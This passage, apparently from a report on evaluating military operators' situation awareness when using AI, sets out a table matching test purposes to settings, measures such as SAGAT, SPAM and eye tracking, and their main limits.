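The other main limit is the setting, since testers can't freeze a live battle. In the table, we assume that testers have a record of the true situation for any measure that scores answers as right or wrong.

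| Purpose | Setting | Measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether an AI raises or lowers SA | Simulator | SAGAT with both the AI and a baseline | Needs the most preparation |
| See how quickly operators can find information | Simulator or control room that cannot stop | SPAM, with accuracy and display use logged | Workload also affects response time |
| Find out whether operators know what they do not know | Simulator | True-or-false queries with confidence ratings | Needs at least twenty statements per scenario |
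| Test knowledge of where the AI fails | Classroom | Predictions of the AI's output on recorded clips | Measures a mental model and not SA during a mission |
| Measure actual SA during a field test | Short separate exercise with planned pauses | Queries on a scripted mission | May not apply to the full battle |
| Assess what operators report in a live mission | Live test with known targets | Reports scored against the commander's information needs | Misses what people know but do not report |
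| Learn how aware operators feel and why | Any | Short survey with separate scores, then an interview | Measures perceived SA only |
| Check whether operators looked at important information | Simulator or fixed workstation | Eye tracking, followed by queries | Looking does not prove understanding |
| Find where information gets stuck in a team | Exercise with recorded communications | Message and system logs, with queries to each member | Takes a long time to analyse |
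| Follow SA in a free-play battle | Live exercise without a script | Expert observers and a survey | Cannot establish actual SA |
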